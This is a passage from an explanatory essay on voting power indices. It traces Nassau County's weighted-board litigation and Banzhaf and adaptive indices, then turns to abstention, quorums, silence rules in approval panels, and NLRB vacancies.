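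Under the court's standard in *Iannucci*, a town with four times as many people as another should have four times the power, rather than twice the power as under Penrose's square-root rule, which Walther applies to the towns of a county. In the 1980 census, Hempstead had 55.9 percent of Nassau's population and Glen Cove had 1.9 percent. The square-root rule would have given them 38.7 and 7.1 percent of the power. Banzhaf wrote to the judge in *Jackson* that Nassau had applied his index wrongly, and he may have been referring in part to this difference between the rules.

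### The plans of 1972 and 1982

State courts ruled against Nassau's old system, but the Court of Appeals let it continue until after the 1970 census, as *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* recounts. The board then missed its deadline and adopted a new plan in September 1972. According to *Franklin v. Krause*, the 1973 decision that upheld this plan, a computer analyst had reviewed more than 2,000 combinations to arrive at it.

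| Municipality | Share of population | Banzhaf index, majority (71 votes) | Banzhaf index, "two-thirds" (92 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (both supervisors) | 56.2% | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Oyster Bay | 23.1% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| North Hempstead | 16.5% | 13.0% | 20.8% |
| Long Beach | 2.3% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Glen Cove | 1.8% | 5.6% | 4.2% |

The court records give Hempstead 54.6 percent at the majority quota, which seems to be a slip. Each of its two supervisors is pivotal in 15 coalitions, and all six members together have 54 pivotal positions, so the town's share is 30/54, or 55.6 percent.

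Hempstead had more than half of the county's people, but it had 70 votes and a majority required 71, so the town could not pass anything on its own. Ralph Caso, the county executive, objected in his veto message that the plan made a majority "not a majority" just to preserve the existing form of the board. A trial court agreed that the plan was unconstitutional and ordered a new one without weighted voting.

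The Court of Appeals reversed that decision. Glen Cove's power exceeded its share of the population by 3.8 percentage points, and North Hempstead's fell short by 3.5. The court added the two figures and found the resulting 7.3-point range tolerable for a local government. The US Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in 1974 without a full opinion.

The 7.3-point error looks larger in relative terms. Glen Cove's power was about three times its share of the population, or 211 percent too much, while North Hempstead had 21 percent too little, a range of 232 percent. Voters who challenged the county's next plan argued for this calculation, but a federal judge found no support for it in the Supreme Court's decisions. Almost any error in a small member's power looks minor in percentage points, so someone checking a panel's weights should look at the ratios too.

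The 1982 plan used the 1980 census. The table gives the number of winning coalitions in which each supervisor is pivotal, along with each municipality's share of the power.

| Municipality | Share of population | Votes | Pivotal at 65 votes | Banzhaf index | Pivotal at 72 votes | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead | 55.9% | 30 and 28 | 15 and 13 | 53.8% | 13 and 11 | 52.2% |
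| Oyster Bay | 23.1% | 22 | 11 | 21.2% | 9 | 19.6% |
| North Hempstead | 16.5% | 15 | 9 | 17.3% | 9 | 19.6% |
| Long Beach | 2.6% | 7 | 3 | 5.8% | 3 | 6.5% |
| Glen Cove | 1.9% | 6 | 1 | 1.9% | 1 | 2.2% |

At the majority quota of 65, the fit is close for every municipality except Long Beach, which has more than twice its share of the power. Long Beach has only one more vote than Glen Cove but is pivotal three times as often. Glen Cove can change the result only when Oyster Bay, Long Beach and Hempstead's presiding supervisor vote yes and the other two vote no.

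The more important decisions needed two thirds of the votes, or 72. At that quota, Oyster Bay and North Hempstead had equal power, although Oyster Bay had seven more votes and about 40 percent more people. An expert for the plaintiffs in *Jackson* called this especially serious because it affected the board's most important decisions. The county had used the same weights for both quotas, but weights that match power to population at one quota may not do so at another.

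### When Hempstead's supervisors vote together

The calculations so far treat Hempstead's two supervisors as independent. The plaintiffs in *Jackson* said the two supervisors voted as a partisan bloc most, if not all, of the time. The plaintiffs also quoted Banzhaf's view that Hempstead's power was not just the sum of its two representatives' power.

If the plaintiffs were right, the 1982 rule becomes [65; 58, 22, 15, 7, 6]. The other four members have 50 votes together, so nothing can pass without Hempstead. Hempstead needs 7 more votes, which Oyster Bay, North Hempstead or Long Beach can each supply alone. Glen Cove's 6 votes are too few, and they are unnecessary if any other member joins Hempstead. For each member, the other four can vote in 16 ways. Hempstead is pivotal in 14 of these, Oyster Bay, North Hempstead and Long Beach in two each, and Glen Cove in none.

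The same calculation for all the plans gives these Banzhaf indices:

| Rule | Hempstead bloc | Oyster Bay | North Hempstead | Long Beach | Glen Cove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1972, majority | 78.9% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1982, majority | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 1982, two-thirds | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Under the 1964 rule, the bloc was a dictator, so even Oyster Bay's 28 votes could not affect the outcome. Under the two later plans, the county had carefully adjusted the smaller members' votes, but the bloc erased most of the differences in their power.

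As with France and Germany in the EU Council, forming a bloc leaves Hempstead's combined Banzhaf measure unchanged, at 0.875 under the 1982 majority rule. Its share of the power rises from 54 to 70 percent because Oyster Bay's measure falls from 0.34 to 0.125, North Hempstead's from 0.28 to 0.125, and Glen Cove's from 0.03 to 0. Long Beach's measure rises slightly.

The court did not decide how often the two supervisors voted together. The claim also conflicted with the plaintiffs' argument that Hempstead, where seven of them lived, was underrepresented. By the *Iannucci* standard, a bloc with 70 percent of the power and 56 percent of the people would be overrepresented. Still, the dispute shows how much a power calculation can depend on who votes with whom. Before setting weights for an approval panel, its designer should at least recalculate everyone's power with the pairs most likely to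 vote together treated as blocs.

### Why the federal courts rejected the index

The US Supreme Court had already questioned Banzhaf's method in *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971), a case about Indiana's legislative districts. The Court called the method theoretical and objected that it ignored party, race, past voting and anything else that affects real power.

The court returned to the subject in *New York City Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989). The board's eight members were the mayor and two other citywide officials, with two votes each, and the presidents of the city's five boroughs, with one each. Brooklyn had about six times as many people as Staten Island but the same single vote. Voters in every borough helped elect the citywide officials, and the city wanted the courts to take account of this by using the Banzhaf index. With six of the 11 votes needed to pass a measure, a citywide official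 is pivotal in 52 of the 128 ways the others can vote, and a borough president in 24.

The Supreme Court agreed that the citywide officials should count, but rejected the index. It said that finding out whether districts have equal power over outcomes would be "a difficult and ever-changing task", and that a formula that ignored the board's daily work could not accomplish it. Instead, the court compared the number of people each representative represented. Even with the citywide officials included, the largest gap between boroughs was 78 percent, and the court found no justification for it.

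In *Jackson*, Nassau County replied that *Morris* did not apply to its board because Nassau had weighted its votes by population and the Board of Estimate had not. The county also argued that the Supreme Court had rejected the index as a way to measure unfairness, not as a way to assign votes. It said that how supervisors actually voted had no bearing on whether each had received the right number of votes.

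The last point has some merit. A county has to assign votes before anyone knows how future supervisors will behave, and it would be strange to take votes from a town because its supervisor often agreed with a neighbour's. But the distinction between assigning votes and measuring unfairness is hard to maintain, because the county used the Banzhaf index for both. It defended its plan by pointing out that no municipality's share of power, as calculated with the index, differed from its share of the population by more than about 3 percentage points.

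In April 1993, Judge Spatt ruled that Nassau County's use of weighted voting violated the constitutional principle of one person, one vote. Hempstead would control every decision if 55 of the 108 votes were enough to pass a measure, but its residents would always have too little say for their numbers if 65 were required. He also objected that almost no citizen could understand how the board voted.

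The population test he applied was crude. The US District Court divided the county's population by six and compared each municipality's population with the result, which gave a maximum deviation of 156 percent. This treats every supervisor as having one vote, so any board whose towns differ greatly in size will fail, even if its weights fit well. Comparing people per vote instead gives a range of about 86 percent. North Hempstead had 14,575 people for each of its votes and Glen Cove had 4,103, against a county average of 12,237. The plan looks less extreme by this test, but the two small cities still have far more votes than their populations justify. The county had given them extra votes because, with fewer, they might have had no power.

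In 1996, a legislature of 19 members, each elected from a separate district, replaced Nassau County's board. A panel that approves requests can often avoid weights in the same way, by giving every seat one vote and deciding how many seats each department gets. This makes the rule easier to understand, but people from the same department may still vote as a bloc.

Weighted voting continued in New York after *Jackson*. Of the 57 counties outside New York City, Walther counted at least 22 with weighted boards in 1976, and de Raaij and colleagues found 16 in 2026. One of the 16 is Delaware County, whose system taxpayers challenged in the US District Court for the Northern District of New York in *Roxbury Taxpayers v. Delaware County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1995). The New York State Association of Counties (NYSAC) still teaches officials about *Iannucci* and the Banzhaf index. NYSAC's slides, *Redistricting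 II* (2022), warn that if votes matched population, a town with more than half of a county's people could run the county alone.

### Working backwards from power to votes

Nassau's analyst was trying to solve what researchers call the inverse problem, which is to find voting weights that bring each member's power as close as possible to a target. This reverses the usual calculation of power from known weights. The quota is usually fixed in advance by a law or charter. Researchers often measure how close a solution is by adding up the absolute differences between each member's share of the power and the target.

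A small board can miss its target badly because there are few possible results. Votes can vary continuously, but power changes only when some coalition switches from losing to winning or the other way round. If the quota is above half the votes, three approvers can divide Banzhaf power in only four ways, ignoring who holds which share:

- 100, 0 and 0 percent
- 50, 50 and 0 percent
- 60, 20 and 20 percent
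- one third each

If the target division of power among three members is 50, 30 and 20 percent, the closest that any choice of votes can produce is 60, 20 and 20, which is off by 10 points for two of them. With four approvers there are 12 possible divisions, and the number grows quickly as more are added.

Nassau's six supervisors allowed more possible divisions of power, but the target was difficult because Hempstead was supposed to have 56 percent of the power. Under a simple majority rule, giving the town more than half the votes would have let its supervisors decide everything when they agreed, so the county raised the quota as well as adjusting the votes. Choosing the quota, as the Jagiellonian Compromise also does, gives a designer more options but changes how easily proposals pass.

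Power can match population very closely on boards with more members. In Hamilton County, which has nine towns, the best possible vote weights at a three-quarters quota leave a total difference of 2.4 percentage points between power and population. In Ontario County, which has 21 supervisors, researchers reduced the difference to about 0.01 points. But Noga Alon and Paul Edelman proved in 2010 that some target distributions of Banzhaf power cannot be achieved, however many voters there are.

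Finding the best votes is also computationally hard. An exact method uses integer programming, which optimises under constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers. It checks whether any votes bring the total difference below a given level, then repeatedly halves the range of levels to close in on the smallest possible difference. In de Raaij and colleagues' tests, it took too long for boards of more than about 12 members.

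Larger boards therefore need an approximate search. De Raaij and colleagues began with votes proportional to population. At each step, their program picked a member at random, favouring those whose power was furthest from the target, and slightly raised or lowered that member's votes. It stopped after 1,000 steps in a row without improvement. In Hamilton County, this search left a difference of 2.9 points, compared with a minimum possible difference of 2.4.

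Some methods of this type work less well. De Nijs and Wilmer (2012), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation*, tested an earlier one and found that it often failed to improve on the weights it started with. Checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. Anyone who receives a set of weights from a consultant can calculate the indices directly and see whether they match the target.

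### How the town of Victor got a veto

Matching power closely to population can still produce votes that look absurd. Ontario County, near Rochester, commissioned one of the four researchers to calculate weights for its 21 supervisors. The county needed a separate set for each quota; separate sets avoid the problem Nassau had with its two-thirds votes. Ontario County's two largest towns are Victor, with 14.1 percent of the population, and Farmington, with 12.6 percent.

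| Quota | Victor's share of votes | Farmington's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 13.2% | 12.1% |
| 3/5 | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| 2/3 | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| 3/4 | 26.6% | 11.6% |

In every row, both towns' shares of Banzhaf power match their shares of the population almost exactly. But at the three-quarters quota, Victor needs more than 26.5 percent of the votes for its power to match its population. It has 2.3 times as many votes as Farmington, with only 12 percent more people. It also has a veto, because the other 20 supervisors together have less than three quarters of the votes.

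Preventive power, which becomes the Banzhaf index when members' values are rescaled to add up to 1, helps explain this. When the quota is high, a winning coalition has few votes to spare, so even light members can often defeat it by leaving. Their preventive power rises, but no member's can exceed 1, so the shares of power move towards equality. At a quota of 100 percent, each of the 21 supervisors would have the same share, 4.8 percent, however many votes they had.

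The search therefore has to give Victor more votes to keep its share at 14.1 percent. Once Victor has a veto, its preventive power is already 1, so more votes can raise its index only by making the others less able to block. The index does not jump when Victor gains the veto, even though its supervisor can now stop anything that needs three quarters of the votes.

The researchers call a veto "undeserved" if a member's share of the votes is large enough to block a proposal but their share of the population is not. When they calculated weights for all 16 counties at a three-quarters quota, the largest town received an undeserved veto in seven. These weights are for hypothetical votes and may not be the ones the counties use. In Hamilton County, the exact calculation gave the largest town even more votes than the approximate search had, so a poor search is unlikely to explain the undeserved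 vetoes.

The index fully accounts for Victor's veto only if supervisors vote yes half the time. A board that voted this way would almost never reach three quarters, and a veto matters most when nearly everyone else approves. A panel's designer should therefore decide who ought to have a veto before trying to match an index, and rule out any solution that gives one to somebody else. The integer programming method can include this as a condition.

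### A propensity equal to the quota

De Raaij and colleagues propose a different solution, the adaptive Banzhaf index. It counts the same pivotal positions as the ordinary index but assumes that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the quota's share of the total votes, such as 0.75 for a three-quarters quota. The yes votes then tend to come close to the quota, so the index focuses on close votes. The researchers cite Banzhaf's own remark that a legislator's power is tested when the others are closely divided.

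In one example, three members have 25, 25 and 50 percent of the votes, and the quota is 60 percent. The heaviest member has a veto but needs at least one of the others to pass a motion. If each member has a propensity of 0.6 to vote yes, a light member is pivotal with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, when the heaviest votes yes and the other light member votes no. The heaviest is pivotal unless both light members vote no, so its probability is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Dividing each probability by the total of 1.32 gives about 18 percent for each light member and 64 percent for the heaviest, compared with 20 and 60 percent on the ordinary index.

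The main argument for the new index is mathematical. If a board keeps growing while each member's number of votes stays below a fixed limit, then under mild conditions the ratio between any two members' adaptive power approaches the ratio between their votes, at every quota. The ordinary index has this property at a quota of one half but generally not at higher quotas. The researchers prove that, among indices that assume members vote independently with the same propensity, only the adaptive one has the property at every quota.

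The results for real counties agree with this. In all 16, the adaptive index produced votes much closer to population than the ordinary index did. In Ontario County, Victor got a veto only when the quota reached roughly 86 percent, the level at which its share of the population would be enough to block.

#### What the remedy cannot do

The adaptive index can give two values for the same rule. In the three-member example, raising the quota from 60 to 70 percent leaves the winning coalitions unchanged, since the heaviest member still needs one of the others. But the heaviest member's index rises from 64 to 68 percent because the assumed propensity has changed. This does little harm when a law fixes the quota and the only task is to choose how many votes each member gets. It would mislead an auditor who wants to compare two rules or who finds the same rule written in two ways.

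The index doesn't guarantee a sensible result either. For any quota above one half and any propensity, the researchers construct boards on which a member with an arbitrarily small target receives a veto under the best possible votes. They expect such cases to be rare when the propensity is close to the quota, but haven't proved it. Hamilton County also has a milder version of the opposite problem, because its largest town has just over a quarter of the population but gets slightly too few votes for a veto. The match between power and population is also worse there, with a minimum difference of 6.2 points instead of 2.4.

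More basically, a propensity equal to the quota may not describe anyone's behaviour. Supervisors do not become more likely to vote yes just because a proposal needs more votes, although sponsors may hold back proposals that have no chance of passing. The researchers offer no voting records from the counties to support the assumption. They also keep Banzhaf's assumption that members vote independently, which other researchers have criticised.

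On a large board with no dominant member, the adaptive index mostly leads back to votes in proportion to population, the method Banzhaf criticized in 1965. That result is reasonable for a large board, because the null players he found were on a board of six. The index would not have fixed the problem in Nassau, because a bloc with more than half the votes is a dictator under simple majority rule at every propensity.

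The same distortion affects much larger institutions. Some decisions of the International Monetary Fund need 85 percent of the votes on its executive board. Leech calculated that the United States, with 17.5 percent of the votes, had only 6.5 percent of the Banzhaf power at that quota, and that it would need 67.5 percent of the votes to have 17.5 percent of the power. Yet the United States can block any such decision alone, which gives it a preventive power of 1. An index of 6.5 percent therefore means that all the directors' preventive powers add up to about 15. The United States has a small share because the other directors can also block many of the coalitions that reach 85 percent. De Raaij and colleagues report that the adaptive index removes this distortion as well.

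## Allowing for absence, abstention and silence

The calculations so far assume that every member votes yes or no. Approvers also abstain, stay away or never reply, and analysts usually count anyone who doesn't say yes as a no. This works for a plain k-of-n rule but fails when a rule treats abstention or absence differently from a no vote.

### Abstention as a third answer

The UN Security Council has such a rule. The UN Charter asks for nine yes votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which sounds as if all five must vote yes, but in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. In April 1946, the Soviet representative said that a no from him would make it impossible to adopt a resolution on Spain, so he abstained, and the resolution passed. Sievers and Daws (2020) report in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*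 that dozens of similar cases followed and that the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971. In 1973, a resolution on a Middle East conference passed with ten yes votes, none of them from a permanent member. Sievers and Daws (2024) explain in *Algeria’s non-participation in 2024 Western Sahara vote is first such case* that four permanent members abstained and China did not take part, which has the same effect as abstaining.

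A permanent member of the UN Security Council has three choices with different effects. A yes counts towards the nine votes needed to pass a resolution, an abstention doesn't, and a no defeats the resolution. For an elected member, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because neither adds to the total.

Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and Reality*, complain that almost everyone who wrote about voting power described the Council and the US Congress as if abstention were not a separate option. They suggest that researchers failed to notice abstention in the rules because their models had no place for it.

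Their alternative is the ternary voting game, which specifies the outcome for every way of dividing the members into yes voters, abstainers and no voters. *Ternary Voting Games* (Machover and Felsenthal, 1997) defined it, along with versions of both classical indices. The Security Council's rule can still be written using points. A yes adds 1 point, a permanent member's no subtracts 6, every other answer adds 0, and a resolution needs 9 to pass. A single permanent member's no blocks a resolution because the total is then at most 14 − 6 = 8.

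The ternary Banzhaf calculation gives each answer a probability of one third. For any one member, the other 14 can answer in 3¹⁴ ways, or about 4.8 million. Changing that member's answer from no to yes alters the result in 108,336 of these cases if the member is permanent and in 53,154 if the member is elected. By this measure, a permanent member has only about twice as much power as an elected one, compared with ten times as much on the yes-or-no calculation.

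Much of that change comes from the assumed abstention rate. When abstentions are common, nine yes votes are hard to get, so each yes matters more. If members abstain a tenth of the time and otherwise vote yes and no equally often, the ratio is about 4.5.

Machover, in *Response to Braham and Steffen*, admits that the one-third assumption has no solid basis. Giving yes and no equal chances makes sense because supporting a proposal is the same as opposing its negation, but abstention has no such counterpart, and he thinks one third is unrealistically high. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) adds that abstention is rare in some legislatures and much more common in others. An auditor should therefore use the panel's own abstention rate, or try several rates if there are no records.

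A rule that allows abstention doesn't always need a ternary game. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* says that an abstention counts as a vote against under the Council's ordinary voting rule, while its *Unanimity* says that an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision. A minister who dislikes a foreign policy measure can therefore abstain without stopping it, but abstaining on an ordinary law helps to block it. Because each rule gives ministers only two effective answers, the analyst can keep the yes-or-no model by counting abstentions as no under qualified majority and as yes under unanimity. Absence needs separate treatment, because the treaty text on EUR-Lex applies the unanimity provision on abstentions only to members "present in person or represented".

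### More levels of approval

In 2003, Josep Freixas and William Zwicker extended ternary games to (j, k) games, in which each voter chooses one of j ordered levels of approval and the outcome is one of k levels. An ordinary simple game is a (2, 2) game, and a ternary game is a (3, 2) game. A panel that can refuse a project, allow a trial or approve it fully needs k = 3.

The extra levels allow different kinds of veto. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index* (2020) describes games with "point-veto", in which a proposal passes only if certain voters each give it at least a specified level of approval. For example, a payment might need "approve" from the budget holder but only "no objection" from the lawyer. The budget holder could then block it by withholding support, while the lawyer would have to object.

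Extra levels also allow many more rules. Five equal approvers who can say only yes or no have five possible rules, from 1-of-5 to 5-of-5. With abstention as a middle level, they have 62, even counting only rules in which a more favourable answer can never defeat a proposal. In *Anonymous yes-no voting with abstention and multiple levels of approval*, Freixas and Zwicker (2009) count such rules by listing the least favourable sets of answers that still pass. The phrase "three of five" in a charter is not enough to determine which of these rules applies.

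### When voting no helps a motion pass

All these games require the answers to have a fixed order, from least to most favourable. An attendance quorum can break that order. For example, a panel of five members, A to E, might require at least three to attend and everyone present to vote yes or no, with a motion passing if more than half of those present vote for it. *Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010) gives the Austrian parliament as a larger example of this rule.

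Suppose A and B vote yes. If C votes no and the others stay away, the motion passes by two votes to one. If C stays away too, there is no quorum and the motion fails. If C and D both vote no, it fails on a tie. The coalition AB wins in the first case and loses in the other two, so no list of winning coalitions can describe the rule.

To measure E's power, suppose each of the other four is equally likely to say yes, say no or stay away. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations of responses.

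| Others' yes, no and away | Configurations | If E votes yes | If E stays away | If E votes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 12 | passes | fails | fails |
| 2, 0, 2 | 6 | passes | fails | passes |
| 2, 1, 1 | 12 | passes | passes | fails |
| 2, 2, 0 | 6 | passes | fails | fails |
| 3 or 4 yes | 9 | passes | passes | passes |
| All others | 36 | fails | fails | fails |

Changing E's vote from no to yes alters the result in 12 + 12 + 6 = 30 configurations, a probability of 0.370. By this measure, E has almost as much power as if everyone had to attend (0.375), but the measure leaves out E's choice between voting no and staying away.

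In 12 configurations, E's no vote defeats a motion that would pass if E were absent. For example, suppose A and B vote yes, C votes no and D stays away. The motion passes two to one without E, but E's no vote makes it a tie, which defeats it.

In another 6 cases, E's no vote passes a motion that would fail if E stayed away. For example, if A and B vote yes while C and D stay away, there is no quorum without E. If E comes and votes no, there is a quorum, and the motion passes by two to one.

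Whether an opponent should attend depends on what the others usually do. Suppose each of them votes yes with probability a, votes no with probability b and stays away with probability c. Attending to vote no lets E change the result from pass to fail with probability 12a²bc, but changes it from fail to pass with probability 6a²c². Attending is therefore better only if b is more than half of c, as it is when all three probabilities are equal. If the others vote yes 75 percent of the time, vote no 5 percent and stay away 20 percent, E's no vote defeats the motion 6.75 percent of the time but makes it pass 13.5 percent of the time, so E should stay away.

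Supporters never have this problem, since Laruelle and Valenciano show that voting yes is always at least as good for them as any other choice. The problem does arise in large electorates. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* gives an example in which 48 percent of voters support a proposal, 5 percent oppose it and 47 percent intend to abstain. If turnout must reach half, the 5 percent can defeat the proposal by staying at home. The commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommends against turnout quorums.

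Machover describes a model by Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen that can handle the five-member panel. Each member first decides whether to take part, and each possible group of participants has its own rule for yes-or-no voting. On this panel, approval takes three yes votes when four or five members attend and two when three attend. Nothing can pass with fewer than three present. The model needs an attendance rate, and Machover sees no reason in principle to prefer one value to another, so the rate should again come from the panel's records.

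#### Rules that give opponents no reason to stay away

An approval quorum sets a minimum number of yes votes instead of a minimum attendance. If the five-member panel required two yes votes and more yes votes than no votes, E's no vote could never help a motion pass. But A and B could authorise something while the other three were away. If a minimum number of yes votes is added to an attendance quorum instead of replacing it, opponents of a motion can still gain by staying away. They could in Turkey's parliament, which had both requirements when Laruelle and Valenciano wrote.

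The definition of a majority matters too. Suppose four members of a ten-member panel vote yes and two vote no. The result can depend on what the other four do:

| Yes votes must exceed | 3 abstain, 1 away | 1 abstains, 3 away |
|---|---|---|
| The no votes | passes | passes |
| Half of those present | fails | passes |
| Half of those who do not abstain, including absentees | passes | fails |
| Half of all members | fails | fails |

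Laruelle and Valenciano found parliaments that use each of these rules except the one that leaves only abstainers out of the count. They recommend that rule because it gives opponents no reason to stay away, yet still requires more than half of all members to vote yes or abstain. It could suit an approval panel, since someone with a conflict of interest could abstain without blocking the request, while a missing reply would count as a refusal. But if four of five approvers abstained, the fifth could approve the request alone, so the panel would also need a minimum number of yes votes.

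### What silence counts as

Approval software needs a rule for missing replies. Suppose three approvers have until Friday to answer, and two approvals are enough if everyone replies. Each independently says yes to 60 percent of requests, says no to 10 percent and doesn't answer the rest. The table compares counting silence as a no, counting it as a yes, and ignoring it, in which case a request passes if it gets more yes votes than no votes.

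| Silence | Requests approved | Yes instead of no changes the result | No instead of silence changes the result | Yes instead of silence changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as no | 65% | 48% | 0% | 48% |
| Counts as yes | 97% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Left out | 81% | 57% | 36% | 21% |

When silence counts as yes, replying "yes" has the same effect as not replying, and 5.4 percent of requests pass although nobody approved them. A requester can benefit from asking when the approvers are busy or asleep. When the panel counts only the replies it receives, 16 percent of requests pass on one person's approval because the other two don't answer.

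Without a deadline, two yes votes approve a request, two no votes refuse it, and any other result leaves it pending. At the same rates, the panel approves 65 percent of requests, refuses 3 percent and leaves 32 percent pending. A deadline turns the pending requests into refusals or approvals, depending on whether silence counts as a no or a yes. Whoever writes that rule in the charter therefore decides almost a third of the requests. The person who sets the deadline also has some influence, because its length affects how many approvers are silent.

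Deputies reduce silence, but they can also change who has power. Suppose an approver and a deputy can each approve for the same seat, and each would independently approve 60 percent of requests. A requester who can ask both will get that seat's approval 84 percent of the time.

If the deputy is another approver, one person casts two votes. *Article 239* of the EU's treaty allows this in the Council but lets each member act for no more than one other. On a 2-of-3 panel, the same limit would still let one person approve something alone, because two votes are enough. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the deputy's Banzhaf measure rises from 0.375 to 0.75, and the other three voters' measures each fall to 0.25.

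### Empty seats and the people who fill them

A vacant seat can have a different effect from an absent member. If two of five approvers leave and the charter still requires three approvals, each of the remaining three has a veto. If the charter instead requires a majority of the approvers in office, any two of the three can authorise an action.

At the US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a five-seat federal agency that rules on disputes between employers and workers, the difference between an absent member and a vacant seat can determine whether the remaining members may act. Under the U.S. Code (2011), three members are a quorum of the Board, but two are a quorum of any group of at least three to which the Board has delegated its powers. In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that such a group must keep three members for the delegation to remain valid.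 Two members of a three-member group can therefore decide a case if the third is absent, but not if the third seat is vacant.

In January 2025, President Trump dismissed a member, Gwynne Wilcox, which left the Board without a quorum. By the end of August it had one member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Chair's Term Ending Means an NLRB of One for Now* (2025). Hundreds of cases were waiting when the Board regained its quorum. The NLRB's *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026) records that this happened on 7 January 2026, when two new members took office.

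The Board's regional staff continued to hold elections and investigate complaints in the meantime. But an employer who lost before one of the agency's judges could appeal to the Board, which could not rule, and Taft's *Agency Update* explains that nobody could enforce the judge's decision until the quorum returned. The vacancies therefore helped that employer as much as a favourable vote would have, at least temporarily.

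Vacancies also change members' power when the Board has a quorum. By tradition, it needs three yes votes to overturn an important precedent, according to Troutman's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026).

| Members in office | Rule for overturning precedent | Each member's preventive power | Board's power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3-of-5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3-of-4 | 0.6 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 3-of-3 | 1 | 0.125 |
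| 2 | cannot pass | undefined | 0 |

From January 2026, the Board had two Republican members and one Democrat, David Prouty, who could therefore stop it from overturning any precedent. On 7 August, the Senate confirmed a third Republican, James Macy, by 51 votes to 47 and gave Prouty another term (Proskauer, 2026). With Macy in office, the three Republicans can overturn a precedent without Prouty. Prouty still has one vote and the tradition is unchanged, but if the Republicans vote as a bloc, he is a null player on such questions.

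An index of the Board's members gives no power to the President or the Senate, because neither votes on it. But when only three members are in office, a President who can dismiss one of them can stop the Board from deciding cases. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Proskauer's *What the Supreme Court’s Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* argues that the court's reasoning strongly suggests Congress cannot protect NLRB members either.

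On an approval panel, the equivalent power may belong to a manager who appoints approvers or an administrator who can suspend their accounts. Under a 2-of-3 rule, suspending two accounts blocks every request. Someone who can also choose the replacements can get any request approved by filling two seats with people who will say yes.

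## Testing the indices against how people vote

Under the coin-flip model behind the Banzhaf measure, voters choose between two parties independently and at random, so percentage margins would shrink with the square root of the number of voters. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked this against state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They modeled the margin as varying with a power of the number of voters and found a best-fit exponent of −0.16, compared with the −0.5 implied by the coin-flip model.

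California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. For a state that much larger, the coin-flip model predicts a margin about a sixth as large, while the fitted curve predicts a margin a little over half as large. Margins in elections to state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national parliaments were also much closer to a flat line than to the square-root curve.

A simulation showed that the model goes wrong by treating voters as independent. Gelman and colleagues took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted the figures so that every national result was a tie, and assigned the districts to states at random. The exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly what the model predicts. In real elections, a recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction at once.

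A citizen's chance of deciding an election is therefore nearly inversely proportional to the number of voters. Gelman and colleagues conclude that giving each state votes in proportion to its population is roughly fair, and that Penrose's square-root rule would give people in large states too little voting power. A rule based on population to the power of 0.9 fits their data slightly better, but they hesitate to recommend it because it is so hard to explain.

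The test concerns citizens in large electorates and is much weaker evidence about members of a council. The voting rule alone determines who is a null player or a veto player, so evidence about voting behaviour cannot change those results. The values in between depend on a probability model, so the objection to them is serious.

### Whether an index has to predict votes

Felsenthal and Machover defend the indices as assessments of a rule, not of the people who vote under it. In Leech's version of this defence, which Gelman and colleagues quote, every combination of votes counts once because every member has the right to choose how to vote.

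Gelman and colleagues reply that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. It can give every voter the same role and still make neighbours more likely to agree. They accept that a voting rule should ignore temporary loyalties, and point out that nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes to make up for its predictable results. But they think a general assumption about voting should at least be right on average.

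The economist Max Albert went further and called the approach measurement without theory. He argued that an index makes no prediction that evidence could contradict, so it belongs to probability theory and political scientists can ignore it. The philosopher Christian List agreed that the indices make no such predictions but defended them as a theory of measurement, which can supply quantities that other theories use. For example, testing whether lobbyists concentrate on the most powerful members requires a measure of power.

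List's answer works as long as people use the numbers that way. A company choosing between a 3-of-5 and a 4-of-5 rule, before it has appointed anyone, can reasonably compare Banzhaf measures. But if it tells its board that each approver will settle 37.5 percent of requests, it is making a prediction that a few months of records could show to be badly wrong.

### Preferences and the power to propose

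Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, objected that the indices either ignore what members want or handle it in ways that give unstable results. Suppose five approvers under a 3-of-5 rule differ only in how much risk they accept, and each approves anything below their own limit. The approver with the middle limit is always on the winning side, but all five score 20 percent on both classical indices.

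Adding preferences in general terms doesn't easily solve the problem. In a follow-up paper, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis argued that if an analyst treats all states of the world as equally likely, the conclusions depend on how the analyst divides up those states. Take an approver who accepts payments of up to £1,000 when requests can reach £10,000. If every amount is equally likely, the approver accepts 10 percent of requests. If the analyst sorts payments into three equally likely bands, with boundaries at £100 and £1,000, the approver accepts two thirds.

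They also objected that no index of votes can capture the power to set the agenda. The EU Council votes on proposals that the European Commission drafts, and an index does not account for how those proposals are chosen.

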